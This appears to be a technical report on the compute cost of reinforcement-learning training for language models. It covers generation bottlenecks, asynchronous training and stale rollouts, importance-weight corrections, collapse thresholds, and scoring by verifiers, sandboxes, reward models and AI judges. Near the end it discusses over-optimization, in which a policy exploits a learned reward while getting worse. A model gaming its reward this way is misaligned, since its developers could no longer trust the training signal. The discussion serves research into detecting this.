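Generation usually takes most of the time in a training step, but its share of that time is a poor measure of answer length. The highest and lowest shares in the table come from the same preference run, before and after a software improvement. Preference tests from that period often limited answers to about 1,000 tokens, but several of them spent a larger share of the step on generation than mathematics runs do today.

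The three runs from *RollPacker* are the fairest comparison between training purposes, because they used the same policy, response limit and GPUs. Generation took 71% of the time in training with an AI judge and 72% in training on mathematics. The answers were also similar in length, so the results suggest that purpose makes little difference when length is equal. They don't cover cases where one kind of training has much shorter answers. As for length, He and colleagues report that generation's share rose above 95% when they raised the limit from 16,000 tokens to 32,000 or more.

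Papers rarely report a separate figure for weight synchronization. *ROSE*, by Gao and colleagues, combines it with learning, and the two together account for the remaining 30% or less of the step.

Agent training requires further computation because the policy must read the environment's feedback at every turn. In *ROSE*, tokens that the policy read made up 77% of the total for the smaller model and 86% for the larger one. The GPU can process these tokens many at a time, so extra GPUs did help here, cutting the average generation stage from 607 to 435 seconds. Keeping the cache from earlier turns raised throughput by up to 3.4 times when GPUs were scarce. In *AutoForge* (2025), a simulated environment took only about one seventh of the total time, most of it spent waiting for a language model that played the user.

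No one appears to have published a breakdown of a step in safety training. None of the runs in the table rewarded the policy specifically for following safety rules, so any figure for safety training is a guess based on runs with other rewards.

### What the main remedies gain

**Continuous batching** lets an engine start a new answer as soon as another one ends. Suppose an engine has room for two answers and must write four, with 100, 1,000, 100 and 1,000 tokens. If it works in fixed pairs, it needs the time of 2,000 tokens. With continuous batching, one slot writes both short answers and then a long one while the other writes the remaining long one, which takes the time of 1,200 tokens. The gain depends on how much the lengths differ, so there would be none if all four answers had 1,000 tokens.

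Filling free slots with new prompts stops working near the end of a batch, when no prompts remain. Wang and colleagues' system then moves unfinished answers between copies of the policy. In their example, one copy was generating 24 answers and another only one, and together they produced 1,556 tokens per second. Moving five answers to the second copy raised the total to 2,180.

RollPacker groups the long answers together. In most rounds it starts 25% more prompts than it needs, with 25% more answers to each, and keeps those that finish first. It saves the slower prompts for occasional separate rounds. This gave a speed-up of 1.48× on code with a 14-billion-parameter model. In *DORA*, Hu and colleagues object that discarding unfinished answers favours short ones and distorts the advantages. In *RollPacker*, Gao and colleagues report accuracy curves nearly identical to those of ordinary training,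 but only for their own tasks.

The best evidence that such methods help more when answers are longer comes from *TAILROLL*, a system aimed at the slowest rollouts. With Qwen3-14B on competition mathematics, it cut generation time by 23.6% at a limit of 8,000 tokens and by 33.9% at 16,000. However, the time saved over the whole training step rose only from 21.1% to 22.0%.

RLHFuse overlaps generation with scoring by sending finished answers to the scorers while others are still being generated. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that the system achieves up to 3.7 times the throughput. But in *RollPacker*'s experiments, scoring and the reference model together typically took less than 15% of the step, which is too little work to fill the wait for a long answer.

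**Speculative decoding** produces several tokens per reading of the weights. A cheap method, often a small draft model, guesses the next few tokens, and the policy checks them all in one pass. With the standard acceptance rule, the answers follow the same probabilities as before. Wang and colleagues give the speed-up with $n$ draft tokens as

$$\text{speed-up}(n)=\frac{a(n)\,t_1}{t(n)}$$

where $a(n)$ is the number of tokens the policy accepts per pass, $t_1$ is the time of an ordinary one-token pass, and $t(n)$ is the time of a pass with drafts. If the policy accepts three tokens and the pass takes 1.2 times as long as usual, the speed-up is 2.5×. If a full batch already keeps the GPU busy and the pass takes three times as long, there is none.

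The gain therefore depends on how many answers are in progress. Wang and colleagues found that 24 draft tokens worked poorly at the start of a batch and well near the end. Answer length matters indirectly, because when a few answers run much longer than the rest, the GPU spends much of its time on only those few. *TailSieve* (2026) handles long answers separately and reports a larger and steadier cut in generation time when this is combined with multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts its own next tokens. Rewards stayed comparable on both models it covers.

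He and colleagues took the drafts from the policy's earlier answers to the same prompt and found that 75–95% of the tokens could be reused. Together with better scheduling, this made training up to 2.6 times as fast. The method works because their reasoning runs use each prompt 50 to 100 times. A preference run that uses each prompt once would have no earlier answers to reuse, even if its answers were long.

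**Low-precision generation** stores the weights in fewer bits, so the GPU has less to read. In *Rufus-Air*, most layers used 8-bit numbers for generation in the reasoning and coding stages, while the first three layers and all of the learning stayed at 16 bits. Chang and colleagues do not isolate the gain, but the Llama example gives a rough idea. Halving the weights saves 8 GB per pass. With 28 answers of 16,000 tokens in progress, the GPU would otherwise read about 75 GB, most of it cache, so the saving is 11%. With just one such answer left, it would read about 18 GB, and the saving is 44%. Longer answers reduce the benefit in a full batch but also create the thin tail where it is greatest. (Storing the cache in 8 bits as well would save more.)

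**Pausing and resuming** long rollouts lets the learner start an update without waiting for them. Once the engine has enough complete answers, it stops the unfinished ones, stores their tokens and continues generating them after the update. SGLang, an inference engine like vLLM, supports this. The time saved comes almost entirely from not waiting for the longest answers. *APRIL* (2025), which proposes a version of the method, describes datasets where more than half of the answers end within a few thousand tokens while others approach a limit of 32,768.

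This method also requires more computation as answers get longer. An update makes the stored cache obsolete, so the engine must process the paused answer again from the beginning. The finished answer contains text from several versions of the policy, which is a form of staleness. *DORA* avoids both problems by letting each long answer finish under the weights it started with, while other GPUs switch to newer weights. Hu and colleagues report speed-ups over synchronous training of up to 8.2× for generation but only 2.12× for training as a whole.

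### When the engine and the learner disagree

Fast inference engines introduce an error that engineers call training–inference mismatch. Even with identical weights, the engine and the learner assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, because they run different code, often with different precision, and add numbers in a different order.

The two programs' probabilities differ more for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. A tiny rounding difference can change the choice of expert, and the two programs then compute the token's probability with different parts of the model.

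The mismatch biases the update because the learner assumes that the answers came from its own probabilities. Write $\mu(y)$ for the probability of an answer in the engine and $\pi(y)$ for its probability in the learner, with the same weights. The update direction is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[A\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mu(y)}{\pi(y)}\,A\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

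where $A$ is the advantage and $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is the direction that makes the answer more likely. Without mismatch, the fraction would be 1. With it, answers that the engine produces too often count too much.

The usual correction multiplies each term by $\pi/\mu$. Suppose the engine gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the learner gives it 0.40. The token appears 25% too often, and a weight of 0.8 cancels the excess. But if the engine gives 0.01 and the learner 0.05, the weight is 5, and one rare token can dominate the update. Truncated importance sampling, to which Lambert devotes a section of his textbook, therefore caps the weight:

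$$w=\min\left(\frac{\pi}{\mu},\,C\right)$$

With $C=2$, the rare token counts twice instead of five times. Some bias remains, in exchange for a steadier update.

The problem gets worse as answers get longer. If the two programs typically differ by 1% on each token, and the errors are independent, the ratio for a whole answer is typically off by about 37% after 1,000 tokens and by a factor of about 2.7 after 10,000. The 1% figure is illustrative, but this accumulation of errors is why a discrepancy too small to notice in short chat answers can disturb long reasoning runs.

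Chang and colleagues combined truncated importance sampling with a method that prevents part of the mismatch. Their engine records which experts it used for every token, and the learner uses the same ones when it recomputes the probabilities. The differences caused by 8-bit numbers remain. SGLang has a deterministic mode that its developers say brings the KL divergence between generation and learning to zero, which would make a correction unnecessary as long as both use the same weights.

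### Are alignment rollouts short?

Many alignment datasets contain short answers. The preferred answers in HH-RLHF, a public collection of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, average 79 tokens. One might conclude from such data that alignment training largely avoids the time and compute needed to generate long answers.

Preference training can need as high a token limit as reasoning training, as it does in *Rufus-Air*. The final stage there trains on the prompts from HH-RLHF and aims at concise, helpful and harmless answers, but the policy has already learned to reason before it replies. Chang and colleagues therefore set the limit at 30,000 tokens, the same as for mathematics and science. The two stages are also almost the same size, with 3,840 answers per round in the preference stage and 4,096 in the reasoning stage, on eight machines each, plus one for the reward model.

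A penalty on long answers probably keeps most of them far below the length limit. The instruction-following stage gives better evidence of answer length because its average is known. This stage rewards the policy for obeying users' constraints and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), so it lies on the border between reasoning and alignment. Its answers averaged about 5,400 tokens at the start and 3,600 later. These averages are roughly ten times the median response in Wang and colleagues' chat data and more than three times the 75th percentile in *RollPacker*'s mathematics run.

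The length of a rollout depends heavily on the policy that generates it, and a model that reasons at length about mathematics may also reason at length about a request for advice. But the reward can change the length during training. In He and colleagues' mathematics run, the average answer grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps, whereas in *Rufus-Air*'s instruction stage it shrank by a third. Two runs that start with equally long answers could therefore end up needing very different amounts of compute per step.

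Generating responses for safety training could take more or less time than for reasoning training. A one-sentence refusal is quick to generate, but written reasoning about safety rules may not be, and a batch that mixes the two would have a long tail of response lengths. Training an agent to stay within its permissions over dozens of tool calls would add the time needed to read feedback at every turn. Without published step times for such runs, it is not safe to assume that generation takes less time than in reasoning runs.

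## Running generation and learning at the same time

In a synchronous run, the learner waits for the longest answer in each batch, whether a proof or a carefully reasoned refusal, and then the rollout workers wait for the learner. An asynchronous system lets both work at once. This saves time but makes the answers stale, because the policy has changed by the time the learner uses them.

### From the queue to the update

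Generation and learning each have their own GPUs, and a queue connects them.

1. Each rollout worker holds a copy of the policy, say version 7, and keeps drawing prompts. It labels every answer with the version number and stores the probability that the policy gave each token.
2. Finished answers enter the queue in whatever order they finish.
3. Once the queue holds a full batch, the learner takes it out, computes the advantages and updates the policy to version 8. Meanwhile, the workers go on generating.
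4. The learner sends out version 8 while many workers are still in the middle of an answer. In some systems they finish that answer with version 7. In others they pause, load version 8 and continue the same answer with it.
5. If the workers get too far ahead, the system holds back new prompts until the learner catches up.

If version 7 of the model generated an answer and the learner uses it to update version 9 to version 10, the answer has a staleness of 2. The design is based on IMPALA, a 2018 system in which many processes played video games and sent their experience to one learner, which corrected for the age of the data.

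Suppose that generating a batch takes time $G$ and learning from it takes time $L$, each on its own GPUs. Taking turns costs $G+L$, and working in parallel costs only the longer of the two, so

$$\text{speed-up}=\frac{G+L}{\max(G,L)}\le 2$$

Overlapping generation and learning gives at most a 2× speedup, and only when both stages take equally long and the baseline always leaves half of the system idle. A colocated run has no idle half, so overlap alone gains nothing over it. Larger gains have to come from other sources, mostly from no longer waiting for the longest answer to finish.

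### One method on preferences and on mathematics

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, tried the same asynchronous method on both preference training and mathematics. When they first posted the paper in 2024, they knew of no published asynchronous RLHF work. Their main algorithm was online DPO, in which the policy writes two or more answers to a prompt, the scorer picks a better and a worse one, and the learner applies the DPO loss to that pair. The workers stayed one update ahead of the learner, so every answer had a staleness of 1.

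| | Summaries | Chatbot | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Pythia 2.8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Rho 1B |
| Scorer | reward model | reward model | check of the final answer |
| Longest answer | 128 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Hardware | 4 A100s | 8 H100s | 4 L40s |
| Generation in the synchronous run | Hugging Face Transformers, all GPUs | vLLM, one GPU | vLLM, one GPU |
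| Generation in the asynchronous run | vLLM, one GPU | vLLM, one GPU | vLLM, one GPU |
| Reported gain | 25% faster | about 40% faster | 68% faster |
| Minutes, synchronous and asynchronous | not given | 230 and 142, or 213 and 154 | 218 and 129 |

The asynchronous runs matched the synchronous ones in quality. Both chatbots beat human-written answers in 57.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math problems, the synchronous run scored 52.2% and the asynchronous run scored 52.6%.

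The speed-up for the chatbot is uncertain. The main results give 230 and 142 minutes, which is 38% less time, or a speed-up of 1.62×. The appendix gives 213 and 154 minutes for the same comparison, a speed-up of 1.38×, which also fits the phrase "38% faster". The step times support the lower value, since a synchronous step took 54 seconds and an asynchronous one took 39, which is also a speed-up of 1.38×. Even perfect overlap would have reached only 1.64×.

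Mathematics showed the largest gain, but the runs differ in model, task, answer length and hardware, so they are not a controlled comparison of training purposes. In the summarization experiment, the synchronous run generated text with Transformers, a library that Noukhovitch and colleagues found to be 12 times slower than vLLM in a test with a 7-billion-parameter model. The asynchronous run both switched to vLLM and overlapped generation with learning, so it is unclear how much of the 25% came from the overlap.

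The chatbot and mathematics runs both used vLLM throughout, and most of the difference in their speedups comes from how evenly their time was split between generation and learning. In the mathematics run, generation took 12.2 seconds per step and learning took 12.8, so perfect overlap could have given a speedup of about 1.95×. In the chatbot run, the times were 21 and 33 seconds, which limited the speedup to 1.64×. Each run achieved roughly 85% of its limit and lost the rest to overheads, such as copying weights and two Python threads that blocked each other. A chatbot run with better-balanced stages might have gained as much as the mathematics run.

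Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that asynchrony may suit reasoning better because reasoning needs no reward model. Checking the mathematics answers took only 0.1 seconds per step. In their design, scoring happens on the learner's side, so a reward model would lengthen learning, which was already the slower stage of the chatbot run. Their explanation is plausible, but they give no separate time for the reward model.

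The choice of algorithm mattered almost as much as the task. With PPO, running generation and learning at the same time cut the same chatbot's training time from 507 to 446 minutes, a speed-up of only 1.14×. PPO also has to train a critic, which slows learning, so overlapping it with generation saves less time. The paper concedes that existing synchronous libraries would probably outperform its setup, so none of these figures measures the gain over a well-tuned colocated system.

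### Which losses tolerate stale answers

The same paper tests staleness directly, using a learned reward. The policy generated $N$ mini-batches of summaries at once and the learner then made $N$ updates, so the last update used summaries with a staleness of $N-1$. A reward model with 410 million parameters scored the summaries during training. A separate "gold" model with 6.7 billion parameters stood in for human judges, labeling the preference data and evaluating the results.

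PPO did best with fresh answers, did almost as well at $N=2$, and got steadily worse as $N$ increased further. RLOO, a simpler method that uses the policy's other answers as a baseline instead of a critic, also declined. Online DPO held up best, and at $N=64$ it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. Noukhovitch and colleagues think the contrast between a good and a bad answer may explain this. The use of two answers per prompt doesn't explain it, because a method that imitated the better of two answers also lost quality.

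Larger policies were more robust to staleness. With a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, even the run at $N=64$ ended close to the best result. Using a larger reward model did not improve robustness.

In the 2.8-billion-parameter summarization run, learning took twice as long as generation, so the generating GPU was idle half the time. Noukhovitch and colleagues used the idle time to write four summaries per prompt instead of two and trained on the best and the worst. The run then needed half as many steps and was 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous one. But the policy drifted further from its starting point to reach the same win rate, and the KL penalty is meant to limit such drift.

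### AReaL, Laminar and DORA

In Noukhovitch and colleagues' design, the workers finish a whole batch before they load new weights. Reasoning runs with answers of 16,000 tokens or more would still spend much of their time waiting for the last few answers in each batch. Later systems therefore let each answer finish independently of the others.

AReaL, which Fu, Gao and colleagues presented in 2025, pauses and resumes unfinished answers, and it limits staleness by controlling how many answers the workers may start. Suppose a batch has 512 answers, the staleness limit is 4 updates, and the learner has made 10 updates. The next training batch is the eleventh, and an answer started now may go into the fifteenth at the latest. Before the next update, the workers can therefore have started at most 15 × 512 = 7,680 answers since training began. Its developers report speed-ups of up to 2.77× over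 synchronous systems on mathematics and code.

In *Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025), each worker loads the latest weights when it finishes its current answers, rather than all workers loading them together. The learner sends each new version to relay processes, which keep it in CPU memory for workers to fetch, and immediately resumes training. The system also moves slow answers that share a version from several nearly idle GPUs to a few, freeing the others to load the newest weights. Combining the answers adds little time, because generating 64 in parallel is about as fast as generating 8. Staleness has no preset limit and depends on how long each answer takes.

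Sheng and colleagues report that Laminar achieved up to 5.48 times the training throughput of earlier systems in tests on up to 1,024 GPUs. Throughput measures how much data a system processes in a given time, so raising it speeds up learning only if each answer remains as useful for training as before. They report that the model also converged in less time.

DORA finishes each answer under the weights it started with and uses a window to limit how many versions of the policy can coexist. The window moves forward only when the oldest version has finished all its answers. In production at the Chinese company Meituan, with a model of about 500 billion parameters, generation for mathematics and tool use was 3.6 times as fast as in synchronous training, and generation for agents, whose rollouts were the longest and most uneven, was up to 6.2 times as fast. In the smaller tests, DORA's throughput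 was only 1.11 to 1.17 times that of pausing and resuming, so most of the gain doesn't depend on keeping old versions.

Hu and colleagues also used DORA's logs to check whether stale answers are worse. Among problems of similar difficulty, the pass rates for fresh and stale data differed by less than 0.7 percentage points in every group. The overall gap was larger, with the policy passing 58.9% of the checks in fresh data and 55.6% in data with a staleness of 1, because hard problems lead to long answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when an update arrives. The median stale answer was 47% longer than the median fresh one.

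Part of that result comes from sorting problems into groups by pass rate and then comparing pass rates within each group, which forces the two sides to look similar. A separate measure of difficulty would have been better, such as the pass rate of one fixed version of the policy on every problem. However, another argument doesn't rely on the groups. The policy's pass rate improved by only about 0.11 points per step, so a policy that is one step old should hardly differ from the current one. Most of the 3.3-point gap must have another cause, probably difficulty.

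The learner may learn less from stale answers even if they are just as good as fresh ones. In DORA's training curves, runs that allowed a staleness of 3 versions improved somewhat more slowly than runs that allowed 1. Each version was the result of 16 small updates, so 3 versions can span 48 updates as counted elsewhere in this report. Staleness limits from different papers can be compared only after they are converted to the same unit.

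### How old answers distort the update

The correction for engine–learner mismatch, a weight called the importance ratio, also works for stale answers. Here $\mu$ stands for the older version that wrote answer $y$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the current policy. The weight of a whole answer with $T$ tokens is the product of its token ratios,

$$w(y)=\frac{p_1}{q_1}\times\frac{p_2}{q_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{p_T}{q_T}$$

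where $p_t$ is the probability that $\pi_\theta$ gives token $t$ and $q_t$ is the one that $\mu$ gave it. In a single batch, these weights can vary wildly.

Take four answers of 200 tokens each. Since $\mu$ wrote them, the updates have made every token of the first answer 1% more likely, left the second and third unchanged, and made every token of the fourth 1% less likely. The weights are then

$$1.01^{200}\approx 7.3,\qquad 1,\qquad 1,\qquad 0.99^{200}\approx 0.13$$

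The first answer has more than three quarters of the total weight. If the answers were 1,000 tokens long, its weight would be about 21,000, and the other three would have almost no influence on the update. The engine–learner mismatch also compounds over tokens, but this example is more extreme because an update can shift the probabilities of many tokens in an answer in the same direction, whereas independent rounding errors partly cancel.

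Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure the damage with the effective sample size, a standard quantity in statistics. For a batch of $B$ answers with weights $w_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{(w_1+w_2+\cdots+w_B)^2}{w_1^2+w_2^2+\cdots+w_B^2}$$

The effective sample size equals $B$ when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when one answer has nearly all the weight. It is 1.6 for the four short answers above and 1.0 for the four long ones, so the long answers together give the learner about as much information as a single answer would.

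PPO and GRPO avoid the product by applying a separate ratio to each token and clipping it. In the example, every token's ratio is between 0.99 and 1.01, so the clip never takes effect. This keeps the update stable but leaves an error, because it doesn't account for how much the probability of the text before each token has changed. Leaving out the ratio can be worse. Noukhovitch and colleagues tried a version of RLOO without it, and the policy's performance dropped to zero at $N=16$, while their version with a clipped ratio kept learning.

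Clipping causes another problem when answers are several versions old. Suppose a token in a good answer had a probability of 0.40 when the old version wrote it and has 0.52 now. Its ratio is 1.3, above the usual limit of 1.2, so the learner gets no signal from it, even before the current update has changed anything. AReaL's decoupled PPO objective separates the two jobs of the ratio:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\mu}\,\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_t\big)\right],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

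Here $\pi_{\text{prox}}$ is a recent version of the policy, such as the one just before the current training step, and all probabilities are for a single token. The factor $\pi_{\text{prox}}/\mu$ corrects for the answer having been generated by an older policy, and the clip only limits how far the policy moves from $\pi_{\text{prox}}$. In the example, the token starts with $\rho_t=1$ and a correction of 1.3, so it still contributes to the update.

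Researchers disagree about whether to switch model versions partway through an answer. Hu and colleagues argue that the resulting answer doesn't come from a single policy $\mu$, which biases the estimated advantages, and they designed DORA to avoid this. They also acknowledge that switching keeps the later tokens fresher. Huang and colleagues switched versions mid-answer, and their best method remained stable.

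### When stale training collapses

A policy trained on stale answers can improve for a while and then suddenly lose what it has learned. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with answers up to 10 steps old and capped the weight of each answer at 8. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed. The current policy then moved rapidly away from the version that generated the answers, and reward and test accuracy fell.

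Their remedy, VCPO, shrinks the learning rate when a batch contains less information than it appears to:

$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho_{\text{stale}}}{\rho_{\text{fresh}}}}$$

where each $\rho$ is the effective sample size divided by the batch size, for stale and for fresh answers. If this fraction falls from 0.9 to 0.225, the learning rate halves. VCPO also replaces the average reward that GRPO subtracts with a weighted average. Answers with large weights and large gradients count for more in it, because they cause most of the noise. This second change makes a step about 19% slower.

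On grade-school mathematics with answers up to 12 steps old, most other remedies failed. Training collapsed when the weights were capped or when answers with extreme weights were discarded, and a more precise number format only delayed the collapse. VCPO matched the result of synchronous training. It stayed stable with answers up to 128 steps old, but the speed gain levelled off at 10 steps, so the extra tolerance is a safety margin.

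VCPO's largest reported speed-up is 2.5×, for a model that solves competition problems with tools. The synchronous run used 420 GPU hours for 300 steps and the asynchronous run used 169 for 220 steps, so the speed-up per step was about 1.8×. The asynchronous run ended with slightly higher accuracy, 27.8% against 26.7%, but on a contest with 30 problems the difference amounts to less than one problem. With equal numbers of steps, the speed-ups were 1.6× on an arithmetic puzzle and 1.45× on competition mathematics without tools.

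In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the number of updates between weight synchronizations, $S$, and the learning rate, $\eta$, to find the point at which ordinary GRPO breaks down. The table shows the number of updates after which the runs collapsed. The results were identical for Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

| Updates between synchronizations | $\eta=10^{-6}$ | $\eta=5\times10^{-7}$ | $\eta=2\times10^{-7}$ | $\eta=10^{-7}$ |
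|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on $S\eta$, the product of the time between synchronizations and the learning rate. Runs with a product of $1.6\times10^{-6}$ or less were stable, and those with $3.2\times10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. A developer who doubles the time between synchronizations should therefore roughly halve the learning rate. Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate, and halving the rate doubled it. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model followed the same timing rule but took twice as long to collapse at each learning rate.

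So a longer period of improvement can be misleading. With 32 updates between synchronizations, lowering the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ only postponed the collapse from update 32 to update 320. At $8\times10^{-8}$, the model was still stable after about 1,400 updates. A team that stopped its test after 300 updates would have judged both lower rates safe.

These numbers look exact partly because Song and colleagues date a collapse to the first synchronized version that shows it. When synchronizations are 32 updates apart, they can only date a collapse to within 32 updates. Most settings were also run only once, although three runs of each setting at the longest interval gave the same dates.

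GRPO collapsed even though it doesn't multiply the ratios over a whole answer, so extreme weights like those in the four-answer example can't be the only cause. Song and colleagues suggest that there is a feedback loop in which stale answers reinforce the direction in which the policy is already drifting. Their remedy, like that of Huang and colleagues, is to take smaller steps when the data is old. But the policy may then need more steps, which would use up part of the time saved.

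### Do limits from mathematics apply to learned rewards?

The staleness limits in the work on AReaL, DORA, VCPO and GRPO collapse come mostly from mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers. The summarization tests of Noukhovitch and colleagues use a learned reward. Their $N$ plays the same role as Song and colleagues' $S$, so a rough comparison is possible.

The numerical limit from the mathematics runs didn't hold in the summarization runs of Noukhovitch and colleagues. They started with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, so their PPO run at $N=2$ began with a product of $6\times10^{-6}$, almost twice the value at which the mathematics runs collapsed. It still did about as well as a run with fresh answers. Online DPO at $N=64$ began at 60 times the collapse value and still learned. These results aren't enough to conclude that learned rewards tolerate more staleness, because the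 runs also had a KL penalty, a falling learning rate, different losses and summaries of at most 128 tokens. Small changes in probability have fewer tokens over which to accumulate in short answers.

Song and colleagues detect collapse in training on mathematics by a sharp drop in the verifier's reward. With a learned reward model, this test can miss over-optimization, in which the policy gets worse while its reward keeps rising. Staleness could worsen the problem by letting the policy drift further before fresh answers correct it, or lessen it by slowing the policy down.

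The gold model in the summarization tests provides some evidence on this. For PPO, the relation between win rate and drift from the starting model was the same at every level of staleness. Stale answers slowed the policy's progress but didn't make it drift further for the same win rate. The extra drift came from attempts to use idle hardware, such as training several times on each batch or choosing the best and worst of four summaries. In these tests, over-optimization depended more on how hard the learner optimized than on the age of the answers. But the gold model is only a stand-in for people, and a summary of a Reddit post gives a policy fewer ways to exploit a reward than a long conversation does.

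A proper test would train the same policy once with a verifier and once with a reward model, using the same algorithm and similar answer lengths, and raise the staleness step by step. An independent judge would have to evaluate the results, since the training reward can't reveal over-optimization.

None of the experiments described here rewards a policy for following safety rules. Noukhovitch's team wrote code for the HH-RLHF dataset but left that work out of the final paper. Safety training would also need a stricter measure than an average win rate, which would barely change if staleness made a model comply with one more dangerous request in a thousand.

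## Scoring answers: programs, reward models, AI judges and people

Scoring changes more than any other part of the training loop when a developer moves from mathematics to safety rules. The hardware used for scoring and the work people must do before the run can start also change.

| Scorer | What enters | What runs | What comes out | Hardware | Does faster inference speed it up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
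| Answer checker | final answer, known answer | a parser and a comparison | usually 0 or 1 | CPU | no |
| Unit tests | code, test suite | the code itself, in a sandbox | often 1 if every test passes, otherwise 0 | CPU | no |
| Reward model | prompt, answer | one pass through a neural network | a number | GPU | partly |
| AI judge | prompt, answer, written criteria | a language model that writes a verdict | a verdict per criterion, or a score | GPU or a paid online service | yes |
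| Person | prompt, usually two answers | reading and comparing | a preference label | none | no |

The entry for reward models is "partly" because a reward model processes a finished answer in one pass, so speculative decoding and other methods that speed up token-by-token generation don't make it faster.

### Answer checkers and unit tests

An answer checker has to recognize the same number in different notations, such as 1/2 and 0.5. *Ring-lite* (2025), which describes a model trained for reasoning, used an existing tool called Math-Verify, which handles so many notations that training needed no separate reward for formatting. Such checks take little compute. In *RollPacker*, Gao and colleagues ran them on CPUs with a limit of 2 seconds each, and scoring took 5% of the time in a mathematics training step.

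Checking a proof takes much longer. *JURY-RL* (2026) describes mathematics training that uses Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. Early in training, a step took about 300 seconds, of which verification took 200. With an AI judge, a step took 180 seconds. The team accepts the delay because Lean's result, unlike a judge's, carries a formal guarantee. The guarantee covers the formal statement, so a mistake in translating the problem into Lean can still produce a wrong reward. The team also counts tokens for the Lean verifier, which suggests that a model writes the proofs that Lean checks. If so, faster inference might shorten verification somewhat.

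For code, the scorer runs the program the policy generated in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or hostile code can't do damage. *Ring-lite*'s sandbox handles about 8,000 requests per second, each in under a second, and gives a reward of 1 only if the program passes every test.

Programs that run far too long cause most of the delay. Gao and colleagues allowed 30 seconds per test case, and about 5% of prompts reached that limit, only to earn a reward of zero. After RollPacker had shortened generation, these doomed programs stretched scoring to nearly 22% of the training time, compared with 13% in the ordinary code run. The team therefore replaced the fixed limit with

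$$T_{\text{timeout}}=\min\big(\max(2,\ 1.5\,T_{\text{anchor}}),\ 30\big)$$

seconds, where $T_{\text{anchor}}$ is the longest time that any correct answer has needed on that test case so far. If the slowest correct program took 4 seconds, the sandbox stops later ones after 6. A correct program that needs 7 seconds then gets a zero, so the rule also pushes the policy towards efficient code, whether or not the developer wants that.

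Sandboxes also break down. *Code-A1* (2026) describes a verl run that trains one model to write code and another to write tests. The team limited each execution to 10 seconds, checked the sandbox every 30 seconds and retried failures up to five times, 60 seconds apart, so a broken sandbox can delay a batch by several minutes. An answer that still has no result gets a reward of zero. The team considers this harmless because the answers in a group then share the same reward, so their advantages are zero.

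That reasoning holds only when the whole group fails. Suppose the policy writes four correct programs, three pass, and the sandbox never returns a result for the fourth. The missing result counts as 0, so the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0. The fourth program gets an advantage of −1.73, and training makes a correct answer less likely. The same default in a preference run would penalize a good answer whenever the judge's server failed to reply. Leaving unscored answers out of the group would be safer in both cases.

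### Agents that wait for their environment

Scoring answers with a program can become difficult when reasoning training is applied to an agent that repairs software. Each code repository needs its own Docker image, a package with the right operating system and libraries. Someone also has to find the relevant tests and write scripts to run them and read the results. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that even advanced automated pipelines can set up only a limited share of repositories, and that many private or old ones have no usable tests.

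The rollouts are slow too, averaging 2,308 seconds (over 38 minutes) in Zeng and colleagues' runs. Scoring added 41 to 180 seconds, or at most 8%. A faster inference engine shortens the time the policy spends generating text, but not the time it spends waiting for commands to finish. Reasoning training with slow tools can therefore gain less from faster inference than preference training with short conversations. But when a language model plays the user, as in *AutoForge*, faster inference also speeds up the environment.

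Zeng and colleagues' remedy is a verifier that judges a code change without running it. The verifier reads the problem report and a known correct solution, then writes two to four questions, such as where the fix should take effect or what else it could break. Separate agents search the repository for the answers using read-only commands. Finally, the model uses the evidence to produce a score between 0 and 1. This moves scoring from CPUs that run tests to GPUs that generate text, where a better inference engine helps.

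The verifier is much less exact than a test suite. On repair attempts for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, it had an 81.0% chance of ranking a randomly chosen correct attempt above a randomly chosen wrong one, a measure called AUC. Guessing would score 50%, and the best general-purpose model used as a judge, GPT-5.4, reached 75.9%.

Training with the verifier still worked almost as well as training with tests. The table shows the share of problems that a 9-billion-parameter model solved after reinforcement learning with each scorer.

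| Scorer during training | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before reinforcement learning) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| Unit tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |
| Dockerless verifier | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepSWE verifier, an earlier model | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |

The final scores look nearly identical partly because reinforcement learning added so little. With unit tests, the model gained 1.8, 3.6 and 0.4 percentage points on the three collections. With the Dockerless verifier, it gained 1.4 and 2.3 points on the first two, roughly two thirds to three quarters of the gain from unit tests, and nothing on the third. With the DeepSWE verifier, it didn't improve on any of them. An inexact scorer can be good enough, but these results don't support replacing tests with just any model.

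### Reward models and AI judges

A reward model is usually a language model altered to output one number instead of the next token. Its standards come from the preference data, so changing them takes new labels and more training. An AI judge gets its standards from a prompt, so it can apply a revised safety rule at once, though nobody yet knows whether it applies the rule as intended.

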